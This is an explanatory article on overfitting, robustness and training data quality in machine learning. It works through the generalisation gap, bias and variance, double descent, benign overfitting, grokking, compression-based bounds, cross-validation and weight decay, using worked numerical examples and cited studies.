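# Overfitting, robustness and the quality of training data in machine learning

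## How models learn from examples, and what overfitting is

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An engineer who wants software to distinguish cats from dogs collects photographs, labels each one with the correct animal, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. Spam filters, translation systems and chatbots are all built this way. The method's weakness is that the examples are a limited sample of the world, and people use the software on cases outside that sample.

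Overfitting, the best-known problem, occurs when a model fits accidental features of its training examples and predicts worse as a result. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs or the setting change. Training data quality concerns the examples themselves, which may contain wrong answers or omit important cases. People confuse the three in conversation, but a little vocabulary from statistics is enough to distinguish them.

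### The model, the loss and the sample

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The straight line y = a + bx has two parameters, a and b. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a larger example, in which a model classifies a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the model has to turn a list of 30,000 numbers into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Training is the search for parameter values that make the loss small. The loss, written ℓ, scores one prediction against the correct answer. It is often the squared difference when the answers are numbers, and it can be 0 for right and 1 for wrong when they are categories.

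Statisticians then make an assumption about where examples come from. Behind the data stands a distribution D, which fixes how often each combination of input X and correct answer Y occurs. The training sample consists of n such pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). What a user of the model f cares about is its true risk, the average loss on a new pair from D:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows D. The computable quantity is the empirical error, or training error, which is the average loss on the sample:

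Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The generalisation gap is R(f) − Rₙ(f), though some writers take its absolute value. Most training procedures reduce Rₙ on the assumption that R will also fall.

Whether R does follow depends on the assumption that training examples and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn call this assumption crucial in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026). If it holds, the law of large numbers guarantees that the training error of any one fixed model converges to its true risk as the sample grows. The assumption is a strong one, a statistical version of the belief that the future will resemble the past, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) cites writers who disagree about how realistic it is. Even ordinary business records can violate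 it. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for Swiss actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer point out that several rows of an insurance file may belong to the same customer, and such rows are not independent.

The restriction to "any one fixed model" is a further problem, because training chooses the model after seeing the sample. It picks, from a vast number of candidates, one that did well on that sample, and part of that success may be luck. If 1,000 programs each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right is about 72%. Such a program has an error of 15% or less on the sample, but its true risk is 50%.

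### Training, validation and test sets

The remedy is to keep some examples out of training. Practitioners usually split their data into three parts. The training set is used to fit the model's parameters. The validation set is used for choices that training does not make, such as the type of model, its size, and when to stop training. The test set is used to estimate the true risk of the finished model and should not be used before then.

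Two sets are too few because choosing a model is also a form of fitting. Fissler and colleagues imagine 1,000 random forests (a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees) that differ only in the random seed of their training. The forest that scores best on the validation set does so partly by chance, so we should expect it to do worse on fresh data. The coin-tossing programs are the extreme case of this effect. Hanada describes choosing a model by its test score as a common mistake. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, add that the data must be split before any analysis, since even using the full data to decide which variables matter can lead to wrong conclusions.

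Even a clean test error is only an estimate of the true risk, because it includes noise from the finite test set. On 1,000 test examples, the measured error of a model with a true error rate of 10% will typically be off by about one percentage point in either direction. For this reason, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the generalisation gap as the true risk minus training error, whereas many writers use test error minus training error.

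The same terms apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots, although these are trained in stages. In pretraining, engineers set the model's parameters by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The input is a passage, the correct answer is the word or piece of a word that follows, and the loss is high when the model gave that answer a low probability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The scores may be based on a record of human preferences, for example, or on whether a piece of code runs. Many of the examples at this stage come from the model itself, so they can be described only loosely as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution.

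### Ten points and three curves

Suppose the true relationship is a straight line, and an instrument measures it at x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 9. Each reading includes random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The line rises by σ with each step, so the noise is about as large as the difference between neighbouring points on the line. We fit a line, which has two coefficients, and a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten, by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the mean squared error. For comparison, we also fit a constant, which has one coefficient.

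The polynomial has ten coefficients, so it can pass through all ten readings exactly, and it could do so even if the readings were pure noise. Its training error of zero therefore provides no information about the line.

When least squares fits p coefficients to n points whose noise has variance σ², the fitted values have an average variance of σ²p/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give 2σ²p/n as the expected difference between the error on fresh readings at the same inputs and the training error. If the class of models contains the truth, the expected training error is therefore σ²(1 − p/n) and the expected error on fresh readings is σ²(1 + p/n). These are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ² for the line, and 0 and 2σ² for the polynomial. The polynomial's expected error on fresh readings is 2σ² because the curve reproduces all the old noise and the fresh readings have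 independent noise of the same variance.

The ninth-degree curve can be much less reliable between the inputs. Its height at any x is a weighted sum of the ten readings, so its variance there is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 0.8 in the middle of the range but almost 38 halfway between the first two points, where large positive and negative weights magnify small errors in the readings.

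| Expected squared error, in units of σ² | Constant | Line | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten training readings | 9.15 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fresh readings at the same inputs | 9.35 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Fresh readings halfway between neighbouring inputs | 7.77 | 1.18 | 10.7 |
| A fresh reading one step past the last input | 31.35 | 1.47 | 184,756 |

(The constant and the line do slightly better at the halfway points than at the old inputs only because the halfway points lie nearer the centre.)

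The constant underfits because it is too simple for the pattern, so it does badly on the training readings and about as badly on new ones. The polynomial has the opposite problem, overfitting. Fissler and colleagues say that a model m overfits if there is a simpler model m′ such that Rₙ(m) ≤ Rₙ(m′) but R(m) > R(m′). This means that m does at least as well as the simpler model on the training data but worse on new data. If we use fresh readings at the same ten inputs to represent D, the polynomial meets this definition when compared with the line. Its training error is 0 and the line's is 0.8, but its error on the fresh readings is 2 and the line's is 1.2.

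Not everybody uses "overfitting" this way. *What is overfitting* (2021) identifies several concepts under the name. The most readily agreed is a large difference between training error and test error, or between training error and the best achievable error. The table shows why the gap between training and test error is a poor guide on its own. The constant has a gap of 0.2σ² and the line a gap of 0.4σ², yet the constant predicts nearly eight times worse. There is also no natural threshold, and *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) criticizes teachers and papers for presenting overfitting as a yes-or-no condition when it is a matter of degree. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the best predictive models in deep learning often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents a lower error on new cases.

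The comparative definition avoids these objections, but it requires ranking models by simplicity, which is easy to agree on for polynomials and much harder for neural networks. It still seems the better definition to keep, because it defines overfitting in terms of worse predictions.

A model of the right form can also overfit. Mehta and colleagues took 100 noisy readings, with inputs between 0 and 1, from a tenth-degree polynomial, and fitted them with a line, a cubic and a tenth-degree polynomial. The tenth-degree fit, the only one of the right form, matched the training data best and predicted worst. With 10,000 readings, it predicted best over the whole training range. The problem was therefore too little data for the model's flexibility. However, much of the tenth-degree fit's extra error in the smaller experiment probably came from extrapolation, which is a different problem. The test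 inputs ran up to 1.2, past the end of the training range, and by the formula above, fitting eleven coefficients to 100 points adds only 0.11σ² to the average error at the training inputs. The last row of the table also suggests that extrapolation was responsible.

### Bias, variance and noise

The errors in the table have a common anatomy. Fix one input x, and write the new reading there as y = f + ε, where f is the true value and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let g be the prediction at x of a model trained on a random sample. Since g depends on the sample, it is itself random; call its average over all samples of the same size ḡ. Then

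E[(y − g)²] = E[(ε + f − g)²] = σ² + E[(f − g)²]

The cross term, 2E[ε(f − g)], vanishes because the new noise averages zero and is independent of the training sample. Next, write f − g as (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g) and square it. Again the cross term vanishes, this time because g − ḡ averages zero by the definition of ḡ. What remains is

E[(y − g)²] = (f − ḡ)² + E[(g − ḡ)²] + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, the square of the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one training sample to another. The third is irreducible noise, which would remain even if we knew the true line.

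In the second row of the table, the constant's error of 9.35, averaged over the ten inputs, consists of 8.25 of squared bias, 0.1 of variance and 1 of noise. The line's 1.2 consists of 0.2 of variance and 1 of noise, and the polynomial's 2 consists of 1 of variance and 1 of noise. The polynomial has no bias because ninth-degree fits, averaged over endless repetitions of the ten measurements, would recover the line exactly. The experimenter has only one set of ten, however, and so gets a single erratic curve. More readings would reduce the variance but not the constant's bias, which *Mathematics of Data Science* classes as model mismatch, a design fault that would persist even with infinite data.

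A more flexible class of models usually has less bias and more variance, hence the advice to choose a moderately flexible one. The decomposition of error into bias and variance is a mathematical identity, but the trade-off between them is only a tendency, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) argues that the textbook account of it needs an update. Classical theory limits the gap between error on the training data and error on new data when capacity (the range of patterns, including random ones, that a class of models can fit) is small enough for the sample size, but many large neural networks have far too much capacity relative to their training data for those limits to be useful.

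### Four different failures

People often use "overfitting" for nearly any disappointing result on new data, including failures caused by a change of conditions. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* introduces the word with a dog that has learned to sit at its owner's command but does not react when a stranger gives the same command. The stranger's voice is a change of conditions, and the dog might still obey its owner every time. At least four things can go wrong between training a model on examples and using it, and they need different fixes.

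Overfitting, in the strict sense, means fitting chance features of the sample, and the ninth-degree polynomial is a pure example. A different set of ten readings would have produced a different curve. Testing the curve on held-out readings from the same source reveals the overfitting, and training on enough extra readings from that source corrects it. Other remedies take less effort, including regularisation, which is any addition to training that favours simpler or more stable solutions.

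A model can also rely on a pattern that is real but unsuited to the task. In one of Hanada's examples, some of the dog pictures show Siberian huskies in snow, no other animal in the dataset has snow behind it, and a network may learn that a white background means "dog". He treats this as overfitting, which is right if foxes in snow are common in D and this sample happened to miss them. The rule is then an accident of the sample, like the polynomial's wiggles. But if the collection comes from sources in which only huskies appear in snow, then snow does predict dogs throughout D. The rule will also work on a test set drawn from the same collection, and training on a million more pictures from it would strengthen the rule. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

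The world may also change after training. Fissler and colleagues note that Swiss motorways became safer over the years, so a model of insurance claims fitted in 2000 would do poorly on data from 2015 to 2020, even if it was a good model at the time. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* observes that under such a distribution shift the true risk R(f) no longer has a single meaning, because it is an average over D and there are now two candidates for D. In the ten-point example, the reading one step past the last input is a small shift of this kind. The line still predicts well there but the polynomial does not, so overfitting and shift can compound each other.

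Finally, a model can fit its data well and still be wrong because the data are wrong. Suppose the instrument in the example reads 3σ too high every time. The line fits as well as before, fresh readings from the same instrument agree with it, and training and test errors are still 0.8σ² and 1.2σ², but the expected squared error against the true values is 9.2σ². Ten thousand more readings from the same instrument would make the line more precise but leave it about 3σ too high. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) remarks that the correctness of the answers in the data is a separate assumption from identical distribution and is often left unstated.

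## Why a perfect fit to the training data need not be overfitting

The ninth-degree polynomial passed through all ten readings and predicted badly. Many neural networks also fit their training data perfectly, sometimes including wrong labels, yet predict well on new cases. Under the comparative definition, a perfect fit is overfitting only if a simpler model would have predicted better, so these networks need not be overfitting. Their good predictions are still puzzling, because classical learning theory gives no reason to expect them.

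### The classical guarantee

Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the data, whose loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the probability that its true risk exceeds its training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With N models, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for t gives a statement about all N models at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h among them satisfies

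R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √((ln N + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

The inequality covers every model, so it covers whichever one training picks, even if that model did well on the sample by luck. For the 1,000 coin-tossing programs and their 20 questions, with δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.50. A program that gets 15% of the sample wrong is therefore guaranteed only a true risk of at most 65%, which is consistent with its actual risk of 50%. With 2,000 questions, the term falls to 0.05.

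Statisticians call this kind of simultaneous guarantee uniform convergence. For a class with infinitely many models, such as all straight lines, they replace N with a measure of capacity. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number d of points that the class can divide into two groups in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so d = 3. The added term is then roughly proportional to √(d ln n / n). With two categories, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Capacity is different from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

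Low capacity keeps the generalisation gap small, but a small class may contain no good model. Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out in a 1974 book, manages this trade-off. The user arranges classes in order of capacity (lines, quadratics, cubics and so on) and picks the model with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. The user therefore picks a cubic over a line only if it lowers the training error by more than the difference in penalties. The penalty favours smaller classes because training error is a better guide to true risk there, and this reasoning does not assume that the world is simple.

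For large networks the added term exceeds 1, so the guarantee is uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

### The same networks on true and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of what a network can express, as a defender of the classical account might hope. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. They trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

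| Accuracy in %, without regularisation | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
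| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the networks could fit them only by memorising them. They did so almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Test error was about 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten categories. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every one, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

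A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the class of models and the number of training examples, n, is the same for random labels as for true labels. The gap on random labels is 90 percentage points, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least about 90 points. Such a bound is useless for the Inception network trained on true labels, where the gap is 14 points.

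Adding regularisation does not make the classical explanation work either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. If we count the regularised network as simpler, the unregularised one did overfit a little, but most of its success did not depend on regularisation. The table also shows that networks that fit the training data perfectly can differ widely in their accuracy on new images. All four networks classified every training image correctly under the true labels, yet Inception got 86% of new images right and the plain networks barely half. The difference must come from inductive bias, which determines which of the many perfect fits training finds.

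### Past the interpolation threshold

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the textbook curve of test error to models large enough to fit their training data perfectly. As the number of parameters grows, test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. They called this pattern double descent, although others had observed it decades earlier.

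The ninth-degree polynomial is exactly at the threshold, because it has ten coefficients for ten readings. Only one such curve fits them all, even if it swings wildly between them. With fifty coefficients, infinitely many curves fit, and the result depends on which one the method finds. For linear least squares, gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss) reaches the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, provided it starts from zero.

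A standard calculation shows the peak. Suppose a model has p independent normal features and is trained on n examples whose noise has variance σ². The noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error on a new case when p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) for the minimum-norm solution when p > n + 1. With 100 examples, it adds 1.0σ² at 50 parameters, 10σ² at 90, 98σ² at 98, 11σ² at 110 and 0.1σ² at 1,000. The same formulas imply that extra data can do harm. With 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 98 raises the error added by noise from 1.0σ² to 98σ². *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect.

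With the extra parameters, the minimum-norm solution also shrinks the true signal. If the signal is spread evenly over all p features, only a fraction n/p of it survives on average. More parameters therefore help only when the features suit the problem. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree. Between −1 and 1, the tenth-degree curve has a mean square only 1/21 that of the constant, so it needs a squared coefficient 21 times as large to contribute equally. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses low degrees as far as possible and high degrees sparingly, mostly to absorb noise. In the paper's experiments, the choice of p mattered a great deal below the threshold and very little far above it.

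Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later demonstrated double descent in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes experiments on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong, and notes that the effect can appear over the course of training as well as when the model grows. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran's group found the effect most prominent with added label noise and weaker when they stopped training early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of overfitting, but it doesn't help much in choosing the size of a real model.

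### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies methods that fit noisy training data exactly by what happens to their error on new data as the training sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest achievable value, catastrophic if it grows without limit or ends up no better than guessing, and tempered if it settles in between.

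A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is tempered. Suppose there are two categories and 10% of all labels are flipped at random. The lowest achievable error is 10%, because new labels contain the same noise. With enough data, the nearest neighbour has the same true category as the new case. The classifier is then wrong when exactly one of their two labels is flipped, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

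Many deep networks used in practice are also tempered, according to the same paper, and the steady rise in Zhang's partly randomised runs is consistent with this. In the benign cases that theorists have worked out, the fitted function is the sum of a smooth part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which passes through the noisy points but has little effect on predictions elsewhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" implies bad predictions.

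### Grokking

During training, a network can also move from a perfect fit that generalizes poorly to one that generalizes well. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) that learned their training examples in modular arithmetic long before they did well on held-out ones, a delay called grokking. A typical task is modular division. Modulo 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

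Song and Ye (2026) measured how the delay depends on model size in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. For each prime p, they trained transformers of many widths on a random half of the p(p − 1) division problems and tested them on the other half. The generalisation time was the number of passes through the training data before accuracy on the held-out problems reached 99%. The memorisation time was the number of passes the same networks needed to fit 99% of the same number of problems with random answers.

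The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger networks learned the rule with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise every training answer. Still larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a pattern called grokking. As network size increased, memorisation time fell faster than generalisation time, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes, the sizes at which grokking began ranked in almost the same order as the sizes at which the two times were equal (a rank correlation of 0.988), though grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller.

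Song and Ye also extrapolated from fitted curves that above p ≈ 168 no network of any size would grok in all ten repeated runs. They found networks that did so at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. This is decent support for a race between memorising and generalising, but it comes from small networks on one narrow family of tasks, and the offset changes with the training settings. It is more certain that a network can have zero training error at either stage.

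### A bound for single models

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that benign overfitting and double descent are not peculiar to neural networks, and that decades-old theory accounts for them. His unifying idea is the soft inductive bias. Instead of forbidding complicated solutions, a method can allow all of them and prefer the simple ones. His main example is a polynomial of high order, trained to minimise

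misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. In one demonstration the order is 150 and γ = 2, so a coefficient on x²⁰ costs about a million times as much as an equally large constant. If the points lie on a line, the cheapest good fit is a line. If they are pure noise and the misfit counts heavily enough, the polynomial uses its high-order terms and passes through all of them. In another experiment, with between 10 and 100 training points from three different functions, a 15th-order polynomial with a milder penalty of this type did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a quadratic.

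The theory he relies on is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, we give every possible model h a weight P(h), such that the weights add up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

The proof is the same as the earlier one, except that model h now gets the share P(h)δ of the permitted failure probability δ instead of the equal share δ/N. Setting exp(−2nt²) = P(h)δ and solving for t gives the added term. The shares still sum to at most δ. Choosing P(h) = 1/N recovers the earlier bound.

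Wilson gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a trained model compresses to a file of C bits, ln 1/P(h) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C, whatever the number of parameters. A 1 MB file has 8 million bits, so ln 1/P(h) is about 5.5 million. With a billion independent examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(5.5 million / 2 billion), or about 0.05. If the training error is 2%, the true risk is at most about 7%. With a million examples, the term is about 1.7 and the bound is useless. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent examples, but Wilson cites versions of the bound that allow for this in language models.

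Unlike the capacity bounds, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A model that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories must contain about 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits of information about them. That alone makes the added term 1.07, which is above the maximum error rate of 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A much smaller file may be enough to reproduce the true labels. Wilson cites Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a related bound to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

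In the two-category task with 10% of labels flipped, a model that fits every label must store which ones flipped, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The bound's added term then never falls below 0.40, however large the sample, although the lowest achievable error is 10%. Wilson says that such bounds describe benign overfitting. This one correctly worsens as label noise increases, but it cannot be used to show that a perfect fit to noisy labels is benign.

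### Is it simplicity that does the work?

Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, object to all explanations that appeal to simple solutions. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, so a small class of complicated models has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training selects, measured by its norm, smoothness or description length. These measures depend on the language used to describe the model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any of them to good generalisation in the way the classical theorems link the simplicity of a class. They think the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which models are good.

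Low norm may not be enough to explain why a model that fits its training data perfectly can still do well on new data. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing a set of handwritten digits raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

It applies less clearly to Wilson's bound, which is a theorem about each single model and does not assume that the world is simple. In footnotes, Sterkenburg and colleagues describe Wilson's version as essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length. They say that bounds in a closely related family are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem.

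Both remarks seem right, but they matter less than the main text suggests. Because the weights sum to at most 1, no more than 2ᵏ models can have a weight of 2⁻ᵏ or more. The bound works because few models have short descriptions, so it is a theorem about small classes after all. If we gave one very complicated model a large weight in advance, the bound would be just as good for that model. To that extent simplicity is incidental, as Sterkenburg and colleagues maintain. But they accept structural risk minimisation as a legitimate explanation of a small generalisation gap, and a low training error and a small file explain a small gap in the same way. In both cases, the strength of the guarantee depends on which model the data lead us to choose.

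Neither the bound nor the classical theory explains why an accurate and compressible model exists for photographs or text, or why training finds it, so the objection succeeds on this point. Wilson reports evidence that neural networks, especially large ones, tend towards compressible solutions and that real-world data are compressible too, but he calls it an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

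Judging from his appendix on misconceptions, he would probably reply that the bound needs no true assumption about the world, since badly chosen weights only make it looser. He would probably add that the choice of language hardly matters, because a program that translates one programming language into another takes up kilobytes at most, while training sets can run to terabytes. This second point depends on the size of the training set. A 5-kilobyte translator barely changes the figure of 0.05 in the case with a billion examples, but with the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 it would contribute 0.53 on its own. The first point is correct, but it doesn't explain why the bound so often gives a good guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues endorse no answer to that question, but they consider several, including that the world is simple, that people collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns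 available, and that a preference for simplicity suits only some domains.

### One distribution throughout

All these results, classical and new, depend on the i.i.d. assumption. Hoeffding's inequality compares the average over a sample from D with the average over D, and in the experiments on photographs and modular division, the test cases came from the same source as the training cases.

A compressible rule can still fail when new data come from a different distribution than the training data. The rule "snow means dog" might take 1,000 bits of code. If it made no mistakes on 50,000 training photographs, the compression bound would put its error below 9% with 95% confidence, yet the rule would misclassify every dog photographed on grass.

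## How overfitting is detected and reduced

The chance patterns in one sample do not recur in another, so held-out examples from the same source reveal overfitting, although they cannot reveal a rule such as "snow means dog". All the detection methods below rely on this difference between samples. Most methods for reducing overfitting make the model depend less on the particular sample it was trained on.

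### Training and validation curves

The easiest check is to plot the loss on the training and validation sets after each epoch (one pass through the training data). If both losses are high and close together, the model is underfitting or has not trained for long enough. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise, the model is fitting chance features of the training set. A wide gap between the curves is not in itself a problem.

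Overfitting in the comparative sense means that another model would have predicted better, so it is easier to detect by comparing training runs than by examining one. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The runs differed in batch size, the number of text sequences used for each adjustment of the parameters. Batches of 512 at first gave a higher training loss than batches of 64, because the model had made fewer adjustments. Their training loss later fell below that of the smaller batches, but their validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose, which overfitting can explain and slow training can't. Min attributes the difference to small batches making the adjustments noisier, which acts as regularisation. The model trained with batches of 16 also overfitted,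 however, probably because of the many extra adjustments.

Another useful curve plots error against the number of training examples. If validation error is still falling at the largest number of examples, more would probably help. If training and validation error have met at a high value, the model needs more flexibility instead.

### Cross-validation

With only a few hundred examples, the validation error depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the validation set. k-fold cross-validation uses every example for both purposes:

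1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into k equal parts, called folds. Five and ten are common choices.
2. Train a model on all the folds except one, and measure its loss on the fold left out.
3. Repeat until each fold has been left out once.
4. Average the losses over all n examples.

The estimate is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the model trained without the fold that contains example i. When k = n, each fold is a single example and the method is called leave-one-out. The table applies leave-one-out to the ten readings from a straight line. Each model is trained on only nine readings, too few to determine the coefficients of a ninth-degree polynomial, so the table uses an eighth-degree one instead.

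| Expected squared error, in units of σ² | Constant | Line | Eighth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten training readings | 9.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 11.3 | 1.27 | 9,854 |
| Fresh readings at the same inputs | 9.35 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The polynomial has the lower training error, but cross-validation correctly identifies the line as the better model. The line's cross-validation error of 1.27 is slightly too high because each fit uses nine readings instead of ten. Almost all of the polynomial's error of 9,854 comes from the two end readings, because the curve has to extrapolate when either is left out.

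Cross-validation estimates how well a training method performs with slightly less data than is available. It does not give the true risk of the final model, which practitioners usually train afterwards on all the examples. The spread of the losses across the k folds is also an unreliable measure of the uncertainty in their average, because the models share most of their training data.

Tuning creates a further problem, because the best of many settings owes part of its score to luck, as with the 1,000 random forests. If 100 settings amount to coin-tossing, the best of them will typically score about 62% in cross-validation on 100 yes-or-no examples. (Researchers who reuse one test set many times run into the same trouble.)

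Nested cross-validation includes tuning in the test. For each outer fold, the user runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining data, picks the best setting, retrains with it, and only then measures the loss on the outer fold. For the coin-tossers, the average result is 50%, as it should be. The method takes a lot of computation, since five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings require 505 training runs. The result measures the whole procedure, including tuning, and different outer folds may pick different settings.

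### Splits for examples that depend on one another

Cross-validation with random folds assumes that examples are independent. Suppose a hospital has ten scans of each patient, all with the same diagnosis. With five random folds, the training data will almost certainly include other scans of the same patient as a held-out scan, so a model that only recognises patients will score almost perfectly but be useless for new ones. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all of a patient's scans in one fold. The same method applies when a dataset has several rows about one insurance customer.

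When the order of events matters, practitioners train a model on earlier data and validate it on later data. For example, they might train on 2019 to 2021 and validate on 2022, then train on 2019 to 2022 and validate on 2023. Random cross-validation folds would allow a model to learn from 2023 and be tested on 2022, although a forecaster never has data from the future.

The right split depends on how the model will be used. An insurer who wants predictions about existing customers may want those customers' earlier rows in the training data, and a grouped split would make the model look worse than it is. Time-ordered splits can show that a model's performance declined under past changes, but not how it will perform under future changes.

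### Penalties on large parameters

Weight decay, known as ridge regression when the model is linear, adds the squared parameters to the quantity that training minimises:

Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σ wⱼ²

The user chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. In gradient descent with step size η, the penalty multiplies every parameter by (1 − 2ηλ) at each step, in addition to the usual update, which is why engineers call it weight decay.

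Suppose the true relationship is y = x, the noise has variance 1, and the readings at x = −1, 0 and 1 are −1.8, 0.3 and 1.2. We fit y = bx by minimizing the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λb². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ), which is 3 / (2 + λ) here.

| λ | Fitted slope | Mean squared training error | Squared bias of the slope | Variance of the slope | Expected squared error on a fresh reading at x = 1 |
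|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1.71 |

The last three columns are averages over all possible samples. A little shrinkage reduces variance more than it increases squared bias, but with a lot of shrinkage the added squared bias is larger. The slope is exactly 1 at λ = 1 by luck. If the noise in the sample had flattened the line, the penalty would have made the fit worse. The best λ in this example is the noise variance divided by the square of the true slope. Practitioners don't know either quantity, and they can't use training error to choose λ because it rises with every increase in λ, so they use cross-validation.

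An L1 penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, shrinks a coefficient by subtracting from it, whereas ridge divides it. The slope in the example becomes (3 − λ/2) / 2 and is exactly zero once λ reaches 6, while the ridge slope never reaches zero. L1 penalties therefore suit problems in which only a few of many variables are likely to matter.

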